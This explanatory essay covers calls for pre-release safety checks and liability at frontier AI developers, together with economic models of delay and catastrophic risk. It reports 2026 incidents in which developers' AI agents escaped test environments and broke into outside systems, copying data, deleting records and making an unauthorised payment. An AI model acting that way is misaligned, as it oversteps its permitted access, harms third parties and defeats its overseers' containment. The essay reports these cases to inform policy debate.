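# Risk mitigation and accountability for catastrophic harm at frontier AI developers

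## What is being asked of frontier AI developers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best known. Their critics want each company to carry out a formal process for reducing risk before it releases a powerful model, and to answer for the damage if the model causes a catastrophe. Researchers have made versions of both demands since 2023. Heads of government, state attorneys general and several chief executives joined them in 2026, after AI agents (programs in which a model chooses and carries out actions with little human supervision) broke into the computers of outside organisations during tests by the agents' developers.

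### Developers, deployers and catastrophes

Lawmakers have no good measure of capability, so they usually define a frontier model by the computation or money used to train it. California's frontier AI law of 2025 sets the threshold at $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. Catastrophic harm means mass death or injury, or damage of about a billion dollars or more, though the exact thresholds vary by law. In California, a single incident counts as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or if it damages property worth over $1 billion.

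The developer is the company that trains a model. The deployer is whoever puts it into use, which is the developer when it releases or runs its own model and otherwise a business that builds on it. Critics who say that "deployers" must pay often mean the AI companies themselves. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley wants the companies that "built and deployed" harmful agents to be liable, and he plainly means a single party. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* quotes Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, who compares whoever releases an agent to the owner of a dog that bites.

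Statutes often use the word "deployer" differently. Under the European Union's AI Act, the company that builds a system is its "provider". A "deployer" is a professional user of the system, such as a bank that screens loan applications with another company's model. A campaigner and a lawyer can therefore agree that deployers should be liable but mean different parties.

### Four separate demands

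"Accountability" covers at least four demands, and a legislature could adopt any one of them without the rest.

The most familiar request is for safety work before release. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint statement, set out in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) quotes its request to companies for "transparent safety protocols, including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". For example, before a developer sells access to a new model, outside testers might try to get the model to help with an attack on a power grid, and the developer would fix what they find.

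A company can still release a model after a bad test result, so some critics also want a regulator or a judge to have legal power to stop a release. Florida's attorney general has asked a state court for roughly this kind of order. It would temporarily block OpenAI from developing new models unless an outside group had approved its safety measures, according to a New York Times story carried by The Indian Express.

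Press accounts sometimes blur the difference between testing AI systems and having the power to stop them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes the Finnish and Norwegian initiative as a call to bar failing systems from the market by law. The wording that Asianet Newsable quotes is weaker. Under it, states would explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", but convening states would not let it keep a product off the market.

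One proposal is that developers pay for harm after it happens. If an agent deleted a firm's customer records, the developer would pay to restore them and for the business lost in the meantime. Hawley's version, as Krishnan reports it, treats AI like any other manufactured good, so whoever makes a faulty product pays for the harm it causes.

A court can award more in damages than the defendant is able to pay. Developers are therefore asked to prove in advance that they could pay, much as drivers must hold insurance before taking a car on the road. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, describes a discussion at the Congressional Internet Caucus of mandatory insurance for catastrophic AI risks, modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on insurance and liability for nuclear accidents.

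### The calls up to July 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter in March 2023 asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter also listed liability for harm caused by AI among the things governments should establish. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, issued a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. In October 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers published a paper asking governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable models and to pause it if worrying abilities appeared.

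At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, to name the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it below that level. On paper, this committed them to safety work before release, but it left each company to decide whether to stop its own work. In July 2026, employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

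### The incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, explain that OpenAI had disabled its usual safeguards for the test because it expected the agents to stay inside a sealed environment, and that an unreleased model did most of the hacking. This matters for the demand about safety work before release because the danger came from testing itself, so a rule that applies only when a product goes on sale would have come too late.

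The known damage was modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models on the site. OpenAI reported in August that the agents had also downloaded source code. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026), OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or service availability. Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (2026) argues for strict legal treatment of such models, but calls the data loss reported by late July "fairly benign".

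OpenAI's slowness to notice is harder to dismiss. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives the order of events. An agent tried to leave its test environment around 9 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it. OpenAI staff found traces of the attack in their own logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, after Hugging Face had called the FBI, and OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. A spokeswoman said that the reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but did not say which. OpenAI's August report dates the detection to 19 July, which is consistent with the Reuters timeline.

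There were also earlier warnings. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) dates the first takeovers of Hugging Face user accounts to May. Metz and Stone write that an internal team at OpenAI saw models reaching the open internet late that month. The company has conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

Other developers then reviewed their own records or had outsiders do it. Anthropic found its first three cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs (Ortutay, 2026, *A timeline of developments in AI safety*). Google disclosed its cases only after The Wall Street Journal asked. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counts 19 incidents on OpenAI's disclosure page by mid-October, of which most happened in May or June and most were unknown or undisclosed until months later. The table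 lists the main cases except the July breach.

| Developer | Who was affected | Known damage | When it happened and came out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Several outside organisations and users | Agents read one user's personal information, copied user data and deleted records at one business, entered unrelated accounts, and released harmful software that real systems installed | Disclosed July to September | Hindustan Times |
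| Google | Three companies | Unauthorised entry | May; disclosed 18 September | Ortutay |
| Meta | One company | Unauthorised entry | Disclosed 5 August | Ortutay |
| OpenAI | Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Entry to a site with aggregate data; no access to personal information, according to the government | 18 June; public on 24 September | Ortutay |
| OpenAI | An unnamed government website | Download of 24 years of hospital-bed data without permission | June; disclosed in October | Forlini |
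| OpenAI | The owner of a cryptocurrency wallet | One unauthorised payment | 26 June; found in September, disclosed in October | Forlini |
| Anthropic | A Philadelphia police website | A false tip about a homicide, which ended up as spam | 18 July; disclosed 9 October | Ortutay |

Headlines have overstated the evidence for some suspected cases. Transluce, a laboratory that evaluates AI systems, reported failed attempts to break into Library and Archives Canada in May and June, but it did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI. In November, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority, and the homeland security secretary passed on a contact's guess that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK found that investigators had traced the outages to a router installation, a software bug and a capacity problem.

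Manifold Security, a firm that sells protection for AI systems, keeps a ledger of publicly reported cases in which agents did harm that their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that the ledger lists 59 cases from July 2025 to September 2026, with a median of 70 days between the first action and the disclosure. According to Hindustan Times, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tracked 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the thirty days to 7 August, which is about 340 in total. The two organisations are clearly counting different things. The disclosure delay is more useful than either count, though it covers only incidents that became public.

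None of these incidents came near the legal thresholds for catastrophe. No account of them describes a death or an injury, and copied code, deleted records and one misused wallet do not approach a billion dollars in damage. The incidents are evidence only of how well developers contain their agents during tests and how soon they notice failures, and the record on both is poor. Ortutay notes that some industry critics blame many of the episodes on ordinary security lapses at the companies. That explanation makes the agents seem less strange, but it hardly helps the companies' case that they can be trusted to manage the risk alone.

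The claim that these harms could become catastrophic rests on forecasts. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known one in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that in six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents that misbehaved in the same way could take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be many times any statutory threshold. The forecast is one man's judgement, though he has access to unreleased models and a commercial interest that would normally lead him to play down such risks.

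### After the breach

Amodei proposed a more cautious pace of development, with stronger safeguards and more cooperation between companies and governments. Finland and Norway issued their call within days. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that twenty-two political leaders endorsed it at the launch, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and the European Commission. The call is not binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the endorsers. The absence of the United States matters most because the best-known frontier developers are American. The White House instead obtained a voluntary accord with the leading companies at the end of September.

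By early October, The Indian Express noted, three public figures who agree on little else had endorsed the idea that AI companies are liable when their systems go rogue. They were Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia; David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House; and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and antitrust agency, under President Biden. Khan wrote that there is "no AI exemption from laws already on the books" and that law enforcers can already charge chief executives as well as companies.

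Huang told the podcaster Ezra Klein on 23 September that if laboratories really cannot contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* notes that Nvidia now owns Hugging Face, so Huang speaks for the victim's parent company as well as the laboratories' main supplier. According to Clubic's *IA dangereuses*, he accepts independent audits but rejects any exemption from liability or antitrust law for the laboratories. The Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also told lawmakers he opposes the "liability exemption" that he says the laboratories are asking for.

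The agreement is limited to payment for harm, mostly under existing law, and some who share it see payment as a reason to drop the other demands. Huang calls the current debate about regulation a "distraction". Sacks thinks safety is the developers' own job and said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that public fear was "becoming a panic". Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wants lawsuits instead of new rules, while experts doubt that American law covers rogue agents at all. Klein objected to Huang that banks before 2008 were also legally liable and took the risks anyway. If Klein is right, the threat of liability cannot replace a check beforehand.

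By 4 December, state lawsuits against OpenAI were under way and several bills were circulating in Congress, but the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on which ideas could pass. Some campaigners had gone further than all four demands, including a new group called Irreplaceable, which wants to halt frontier development.

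In a survey of 2,051 adults on 16 to 18 September, people wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of US adults said that AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten called it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), which reports the poll.

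## The imbalance between benefits and irreversible harm

Critics who want checks before a release and compensation after a disaster usually argue first that the stakes are unequal. Julie Guirado, who directs the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit critical of the technology industry, uses Anthropic's model Mythos to make this argument in Persuasion (2026). Anthropic discovered that the model could find unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It judged Mythos too dangerous to release to the public and gave it to selected partners, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so they could repair the flaws. Guirado objects that a single company built the model, judged the danger, chose the remedy and told everyone else afterwards.

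Written out in steps, the argument that she and other critics rely on is this:

1. Most of the benefits of a release survive a delay.
2. Nobody can reverse the worst harm or compensate its victims.
3. The gains go largely to the company and its customers, while everyone bears the risk.
4. The people at risk have not agreed to it.
5. So whoever releases a model must first show that it is safe enough.

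The four premises are true of some releases and harms, but none is true of all of them, so whether they apply depends largely on which case a critic has in mind.

### Jonas, Arrow and Fisher, and Sunstein

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas made the moral case for this argument in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. He argued that modern technology has effects so large and so distant that its makers cannot predict them, and that when predictions conflict, people should give more weight to the bad one. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes his rule that nobody may stake "the existence or essence of man as a whole" on an action. Under this rule, people may gamble with their own savings but not with humanity's survival, however good the odds, because it does not belong to them.

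Jonas's rule covers only threats to humanity as a whole, so it does not settle what to do about a model that might help someone attack a power grid. It also does not account for probability, so applied literally it would forbid any action that could conceivably lead to extinction, which usually includes actions involving a powerful technology.

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued for caution in deciding whether to develop wild land. If nobody can undo the development, and the owner will know more about its costs later, then waiting has a value, called option value, that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out.

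Suppose that releasing a model brings $100 billion in benefits, with a 5% chance that it also causes an irreversible loss of $1 trillion. The expected loss is $50 billion, so releasing the model now is worth $50 billion. Now suppose that waiting a year reduces the benefits by $10 billion but reveals whether the model is dangerous. The company then releases it only in the 95% of cases where it is safe, so waiting is worth 0.95 × $90 billion, or $85.5 billion. Waiting is better, even though immediate release already looked worthwhile. But if the year reveals nothing, the company faces the same risk for smaller benefits, release is worth only $40 billion, and it should have released the model at once. The option value of waiting therefore depends on someone learning more about the risk during the delay.

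Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, applied this reasoning to regulation. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he proposed that regulators who do not know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is should buy an "option" to prevent it later. If the worst case is a catastrophe, he would have them take special precautions against it. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), he describes paying a premium to keep things as they are while new information comes in, though such a premium can be too high.

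### Benefits that can wait, and lives that cannot

For most uses of a frontier model, the claim that benefits survive a delay is plainly right. A programmer who gets a better coding assistant in September instead of June loses three months of the improvement and keeps the rest, and in the meantime still has the old assistant. Mythos also shows that a developer can serve an urgent use while the public waits, since the selected partners could start on repairs straight away. (The wait did not keep the model safe: according to Persuasion, unauthorised users had got into Mythos within a few weeks.)

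The imbalance between benefits and irreversible harm is harder to defend in medicine. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that powerful AI could compress fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five to ten. If he is right, delaying AI would also delay treatments, and people would die waiting for them. Those deaths would be as irreversible as any that AI might cause.

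The philosopher Nick Bostrom has built the fullest version of this objection. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers AI that far exceeds human abilities and asks when people alive today should want it, leaving future generations aside. About 170,000 people die every day without it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a chance $x$ of killing everyone, the launch raises life expectancy when

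$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40,$$

which is true for any $x$ below about 97%. Nearly all of that startling figure comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same inequality would put the cutoff at 33%.

Immediate launch and no launch are not the only options, so Bostrom also works out how long to wait. Let $p_0$ be the chance of catastrophe today, $r$ the yearly rate at which safety work shrinks it, $m_0$ the death rate before superintelligence and $m_1$ the death rate after it. The best delay is

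$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\,\ln\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1},$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Take safety work that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. With a starting risk of 20%, the best delay comes to about eight months; with 50%, to a little over nine years; below about 19%, to nothing.

The last cutoff assumes a life expectancy of 40 years at a constant death rate, which means that 2.5% of people die each year. This assumption favours launching sooner. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, among about 8.2 billion people, is only about 0.76% a year. With that rate in the formula, immediate launch is best only when the risk is below about 6%.

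Bostrom's paper has drawn angry replies. In *Full Speed Ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads it as a case for acceleration and finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that the analysis does not on its own support any policy. Parts of it also support the critics' side. In his more detailed models, safety work goes fastest once the dangerous system exists and researchers can study it, so the best course is often to develop quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. That is close to a demand for serious checks just before release. He also expects AI short of superintelligence to reduce deaths slowly, because new treatments must go through clinical trials.

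The objection that delay holds up cures is much stronger against a long halt to the whole field than against holding back one model for three months. Holding back one model delays cures by three months only if the model was essential to finding them and medical researchers could not get early access. A developer who cites dying patients should be able to name the research that the delay would hold up.

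### What cannot be undone

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is irreversible in a sense, since time runs one way. He distinguishes the loss of flexibility, which Arrow and Fisher measured, from the loss of something distinctive that no payment can replace. Mass death is irreversible in both senses. A billion dollars of property damage, which is also a catastrophe under California's law, may be irreversible in neither, because owners can rebuild and the company can compensate them if it has enough money. Irreversibility therefore supports special treatment for only some of the harms that legislators call catastrophic.

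A release can be irreversible even when the harm is small. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, but once the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), nobody can recall the copies. The case for waiting is therefore stronger for a downloadable model than for an otherwise identical one that customers reach over the internet. An intermediate case is a model that the developer could withdraw in principle but that businesses, schools or hospitals have come to depend on.

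### Who gains, who bears the risk, and who agreed

The premise that gains go "largely" to the company and its customers is truer of revenue than of benefits in general. Customers are a large group, and people who never use a model would still benefit from a drug discovered with its help. The executives also share the most extreme risk, human extinction.

The danger that executives share with everyone else offers less protection than one might hope. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even riskier gambles. An executive who hopes for wealth, fame or a longer life can have good selfish reasons to take a bet that is bad for the world, even if it could kill him too.

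People at risk also disagree about how much risk is worthwhile. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. People who are young and comfortable have reason to prefer a later one. So although everyone bears the risk, some people might accept it.

Consent raises a similar difficulty. Nobody asked the public whether Anthropic should build Mythos. But chemical plants open without the individual consent of every neighbour, and a rule requiring such consent would also rule out delay, since a patient waiting for a cure has not agreed to wait. Modern states handle such risks by letting an accountable public body decide for everyone. The premise therefore supports a public decision rather than a veto for each person, and it counts against a private company deciding alone, which is Guirado's original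 complaint.

### An economic model of waiting and learning

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman combine several of these premises in one model. The model economy has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology might lead to a disaster. If it does, the disaster damages every sector that has switched, in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming.

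In the simplest version, where both technologies suit a sector equally well, society should let the sector switch when

$$Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(\delta-1)\,Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right].$$

The left side is the gain from switching now, which is output with the new technology, $Q_N$, minus output with the old, $Q_O$. The right side is the expected loss. It multiplies the current belief that a disaster is coming ($\mu$), the yearly rate at which it would arrive ($\lambda$), the chance that the sector cannot switch back ($\eta$), and the value at stake. Here $\delta$ is the damage as a multiple of the sector's output, $\rho$ is the discount rate, and $g_O$ and $g_N$ are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

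The worked example assumes a 20% initial chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years before it would strike, a 50% chance that a sector cannot switch back, and damage of one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance that one is coming falls from 20% to about 8%. The best path takes about 40 years to reach every sector if the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

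In this model, a more capable technology should spread more slowly because it also does more damage when it goes wrong, and because a short delay loses only a small share of the future's total value when growth is fast. The result reverses if the damage is small compared with what a sector produces.

Private firms face the same condition, except that they count only the damage that falls on themselves. This shrinks the right-hand side, so they switch too soon. They may also switch in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. This result expresses the premise about private gain and shared risk mathematically, and it holds even when every firm is honest and well informed.

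Acemoglu and Lensman's numbers deserve less trust than the mechanism they describe. They call their paper a first attempt and ask readers to interpret it with caution. They model the spread of a technology through an economy, not the release of a single product. They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed regardless of how few sectors use the technology. OpenAI has long defended "iterative deployment", or releasing models in stages, by arguing that people learn about dangers mainly through use. To the extent that this is true, society learns less by waiting than the model assumes. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge the point and suggest that it could justify experiments in a few sectors.

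### How much risk would growth be worth?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked how large a chance of human extinction people should accept in return for much faster growth. In the first model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, some six times average consumption. This multiple rises as people become richer, so society should use the AI until it reaches ten, the growth rate divided by the extinction rate.

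How long it takes for life to be worth ten times consumption depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to people's welfare (log utility), consumption must first rise 55-fold, which takes 40 years and brings the accumulated chance of extinction to one in three. If extra income loses its value faster, so that welfare approaches a ceiling, society should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the yearly extinction risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should not start in either case. Jones says he made up these risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

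In a second model, the extinction risk comes all at once, when society adopts the AI. The table gives what Jones calculates as the largest risk worth taking. A higher $\gamma$ means people are more averse to risk and extra income loses its value faster.

| $\gamma$ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% |
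| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

For people with a realistic aversion to risk, even unlimited consumption justifies only a few percent risk of death. Longer lives can justify more risk, because the reduction in other deaths offsets the added danger. Jones and Bostrom independently find that tolerance for large risks depends mainly on the potential medical benefits. The left-hand column therefore applies to anyone who doubts that AI will halve death rates.

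Jones left out the option of waiting while safety improves. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) adds extensions, including a decision to pause. Houlden later found an error in his code, and the corrected version shows that pausing is best in some cases where his original table had no pause. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse than that, and Jones notes that their view could lead to lower cutoffs.

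### The price of a delay

A regulator with one model on the desk needs a simpler calculation. Let a delay cost $C$, and let it reduce by $d$ the probability of a loss $L$. The delay pays when

$$d \times L > C.$$

With $C$ = $200 billion and $L$ = $10 trillion, $d$ must exceed 2 percentage points. For example, safety work that cut the chance of the disaster from 5% to 2% would be enough. The next table keeps the cost at $200 billion and varies the loss.

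| Loss avoided | Reduction in probability needed |
|---|---|
| $1 billion (California's threshold for property damage) | No reduction is large enough |
| $300 billion | 67 percentage points |
| $1 trillion | 20 percentage points |
| $10 trillion | 2 percentage points |
| $100 trillion (a little less than a year of world output) | 0.2 percentage points |

The second row is about the size of the damage that Amodei forecast in September. A harm of that size would justify a $200 billion delay only if it was likely and the delay prevented most of it. But $200 billion is a high cost for delaying one release. A three-month delay that cost $5 billion would be worth it if it cut the probability of a $300 billion loss by 1.7 percentage points. Critics can therefore argue for a delay by showing either that the possible loss runs into trillions or that the delay is cheap. The second is usually easier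 to show.

Delaying a model's release is useful only to the extent that it reduces risk. Even if a model had a 20% chance of causing disaster, a delay would be worthless if nobody used the time to make it safer. A month of testing may be well worth the delay if it could remove even a small risk.

The method fails when the loss has no price. Jones uses a value of about $10 million per life, which would put the loss of eight billion lives at $80 quadrillion, and counting future generations makes $L$ even larger. At $80 quadrillion, a delay costing $200 billion would be justified if it reduced the chance of extinction by one in 400,000. No test or forecast can detect so small a change, so the calculation would justify almost any delay that someone claimed was helpful. The $10 million figure also comes from decisions about small individual risks, and nobody knows whether it makes sense for a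 whole species.

An infinite $L$ is worse, because even a tiny reduction in risk would justify any sacrifice, including a permanent ban. The same reasoning would justify rushing ahead if someone thought that AI might prevent a deadly pandemic, and we can't use arithmetic to choose between two infinite losses. For extinction, a government has to decide directly what probability it will tolerate, as regulators do when they set numerical limits for other technologies.

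### Estimates from the people who build the models

The Associated Press reported in December that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in 2025 that there was a one-in-four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the agency that the companies themselves say there is a good chance that human life ends if they build superintelligence. He called this "comparable to playing Russian roulette". With one bullet in six chambers, the risk in Russian roulette is about 17%, lower than Amodei's 25%.

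Bostrom rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because someone who declines to play goes home safe, while people who decline superintelligence go on dying of disease and old age. He prefers to compare the choice to that of a heart patient who must choose between a dangerous operation now and a slow decline. That is fair about the alternatives, but it omits the other half of Russell's point, which is that the laboratories would be making the decision for everybody, whereas the patient decides only for himself.

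Amodei's 25% estimate is weaker evidence than it sounds because it covers the whole future of AI, not any one release, and "really, really badly" could include a dictatorship as well as extinction. Most importantly, it does not measure how much a six-month delay would reduce the danger, which the delay calculation requires. Still, it shows that the head of a leading developer does not consider the risk negligible. His company would struggle to claim later that a catastrophe was unforeseeable, and the public has good reason to ask the company for its evidence now.

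In a 2024 essay, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. There are no past extinctions by AI to count, as an insurer counts past house fires, and no known laws that predict how future AI will behave, as there are for an asteroid's path. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, which is hard to check for events so rare.

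The surveys partly support them. Acemoglu and Lensman based their 20% on a 2022 survey of AI researchers in which, they report, the median estimate of existential risk was about 10%. That question was about humans failing to control AI. The median was 5% for a question about human extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI advances of any kind. A broader danger cannot be less likely than one of its parts, so at least one of these figures reflects the wording of the question more than any knowledge of the risk.

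Narayanan and Kapoor have a strong case against policies that need a precise probability, such as banning all models above a 3% chance of extinction, but a weaker one against precaution in general. A company that releases a model is also acting on a judgement that the probability of disaster is low enough, and that judgement is no better founded than the pessimist's. Option value requires some serious chance of irreversible harm and a good prospect of learning more soon, not a precise probability. Testing whether a model can plan a cyberattack is worthwhile whether the tester's estimate of disaster is 1% or 10%.

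### The burden of proof

When the evidence about a product's safety is inconclusive, the side with the burden of proof loses. Most products go on sale without prior approval, and the buyer or the state must show afterwards that they were dangerous. Medicines are the familiar exception, since the manufacturer must first prove they are safe. The critics want the same rule for frontier models.

Sunstein is the best-known opponent of such rules in their strong form, which forbids any risky step without proof of safety. He argues in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) and *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this would forbid everything, because inaction is risky too. If a developer must prove that release is safe, someone could just as reasonably require the government to prove that delay is safe, and it could not do so when 170,000 people die each day. He does not object to weaker versions, under which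 a lack of certainty does not excuse a failure to act.

The Center for Progressive Reform, an American network of scholars who favour stronger regulation, replies that the risks on the two sides of a choice are often unequal. It contrasts offshore oil drilling, which may end in catastrophe, with saving energy, which has no appreciable danger. Briefly delaying a chatbot upgrade seems to carry similarly little danger. Sunstein's objection is strong when hospitals urgently need a model, because delaying it could cause serious harm.

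Much also depends on what the developer has to prove. Nobody can prove that a general-purpose model will never contribute to a disaster, so requiring proof that it is "safe" would amount to a ban. A company could, however, show that a model is safe enough for a stated use, by a known standard. Bostrom warns that regulators may find such a standard hard to write. His model of safety testing assumes that tests can identify a clearly terrible system but usually cannot distinguish a 10% risk of catastrophe from a 20% one. Testing still improves the decision on average, as long as the decision-maker is willing to act on the results.

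In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) recommend that a regulator decide in two stages. It first chooses between immediate release and a trial in a sandbox, a restricted setting in which developers can test a system before the public gets it. After the trial, it either allows the release or has the system withdrawn. They find that taxes on the expected harm do not achieve the same result, because people disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what developers really expect. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a different kind of sandbox, in which sectors with little potential for harm may use the technology freely while the most dangerous ones wait.

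Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds instead that liability after the event works better than restrictions beforehand in many scenarios. His result is a useful warning against checking everything in advance. It is least persuasive for catastrophic, irreversible harm, because a company cannot pay for losses far larger than its assets, and nobody would be left to sue it after an extinction.

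### If a rival releases first

Developers often answer that restraint by one company only gives the lead to a less careful one. Governments make the same argument about countries. The Associated Press reports that President Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder an industry he sees as critical to global competition. Guirado sees the belief that "if I don't build it, someone else will" as the problem itself, because every competitor can say it and they all then go faster than any of them would like. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, modelled such a race and found that more teams or greater hostility between them can make a disaster more likely.

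The objection is valid within its limits, and the delay calculation should include it. Suppose that a company's delay lowers the risk from its own model by 3 percentage points. If the gap in the market leads a careless rival to release early, and this adds 2 points, the net reduction is 1 point. With a potential loss of $10 trillion, that reduction is worth $100 billion, so a delay that costs $200 billion is no longer justified. If the rival adds more than 3 points, the delay increases the overall risk.

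That result depends on the rival being free to go ahead. A rule that binds every company in a country stops domestic rivals from doing so, though not foreign ones, so the race objection is a strong argument against relying on one company's conscience but a much weaker one against a common legal duty. The objection also assumes that the rival is close behind and would behave worse, and a company that invokes it ought to show both. Bostrom finds a voluntary pause by the leader relatively attractive, since the leader can use its lead to take extra precautions and the pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he thinks any current lead is a few months.

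China is a harder case because American law doesn't bind Chinese laboratories. Bostrom writes that a national pause could backfire by pushing the work to less cooperative states, driving it underground, or passing it to the military under a national security exemption. He thinks a limited bargain is possible if the two countries are equally advanced when dangerous systems are close to being built. Both would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors would check that the biggest computing centres are idle. Without inspection, each side would have reason to suspect the other of cheating.

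Most of the checks critics ask for are far smaller than a national pause. A month of testing before release shortens a lead by at most a month, and by less if testing starts while the model is still in training. Governments can also prepare without slowing development. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that states should build the capacity to act before the dangers are unmistakable, because by then it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. Hiring experts who can evaluate frontier models has option value in Arrow and Fisher's sense, and it gives no rival an advantage.

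## What a formal risk-mitigation process before release consists of

To weigh a delay against a disaster, a developer has to estimate how likely the disaster is and how much a precaution would reduce that likelihood. Older dangerous industries make such estimates through risk management, a fixed series of steps with written results that outsiders can check. In 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* set out a version for AI in which companies would assess the risks, set thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards at each threshold, and prepare to pause if the safeguards were not ready.

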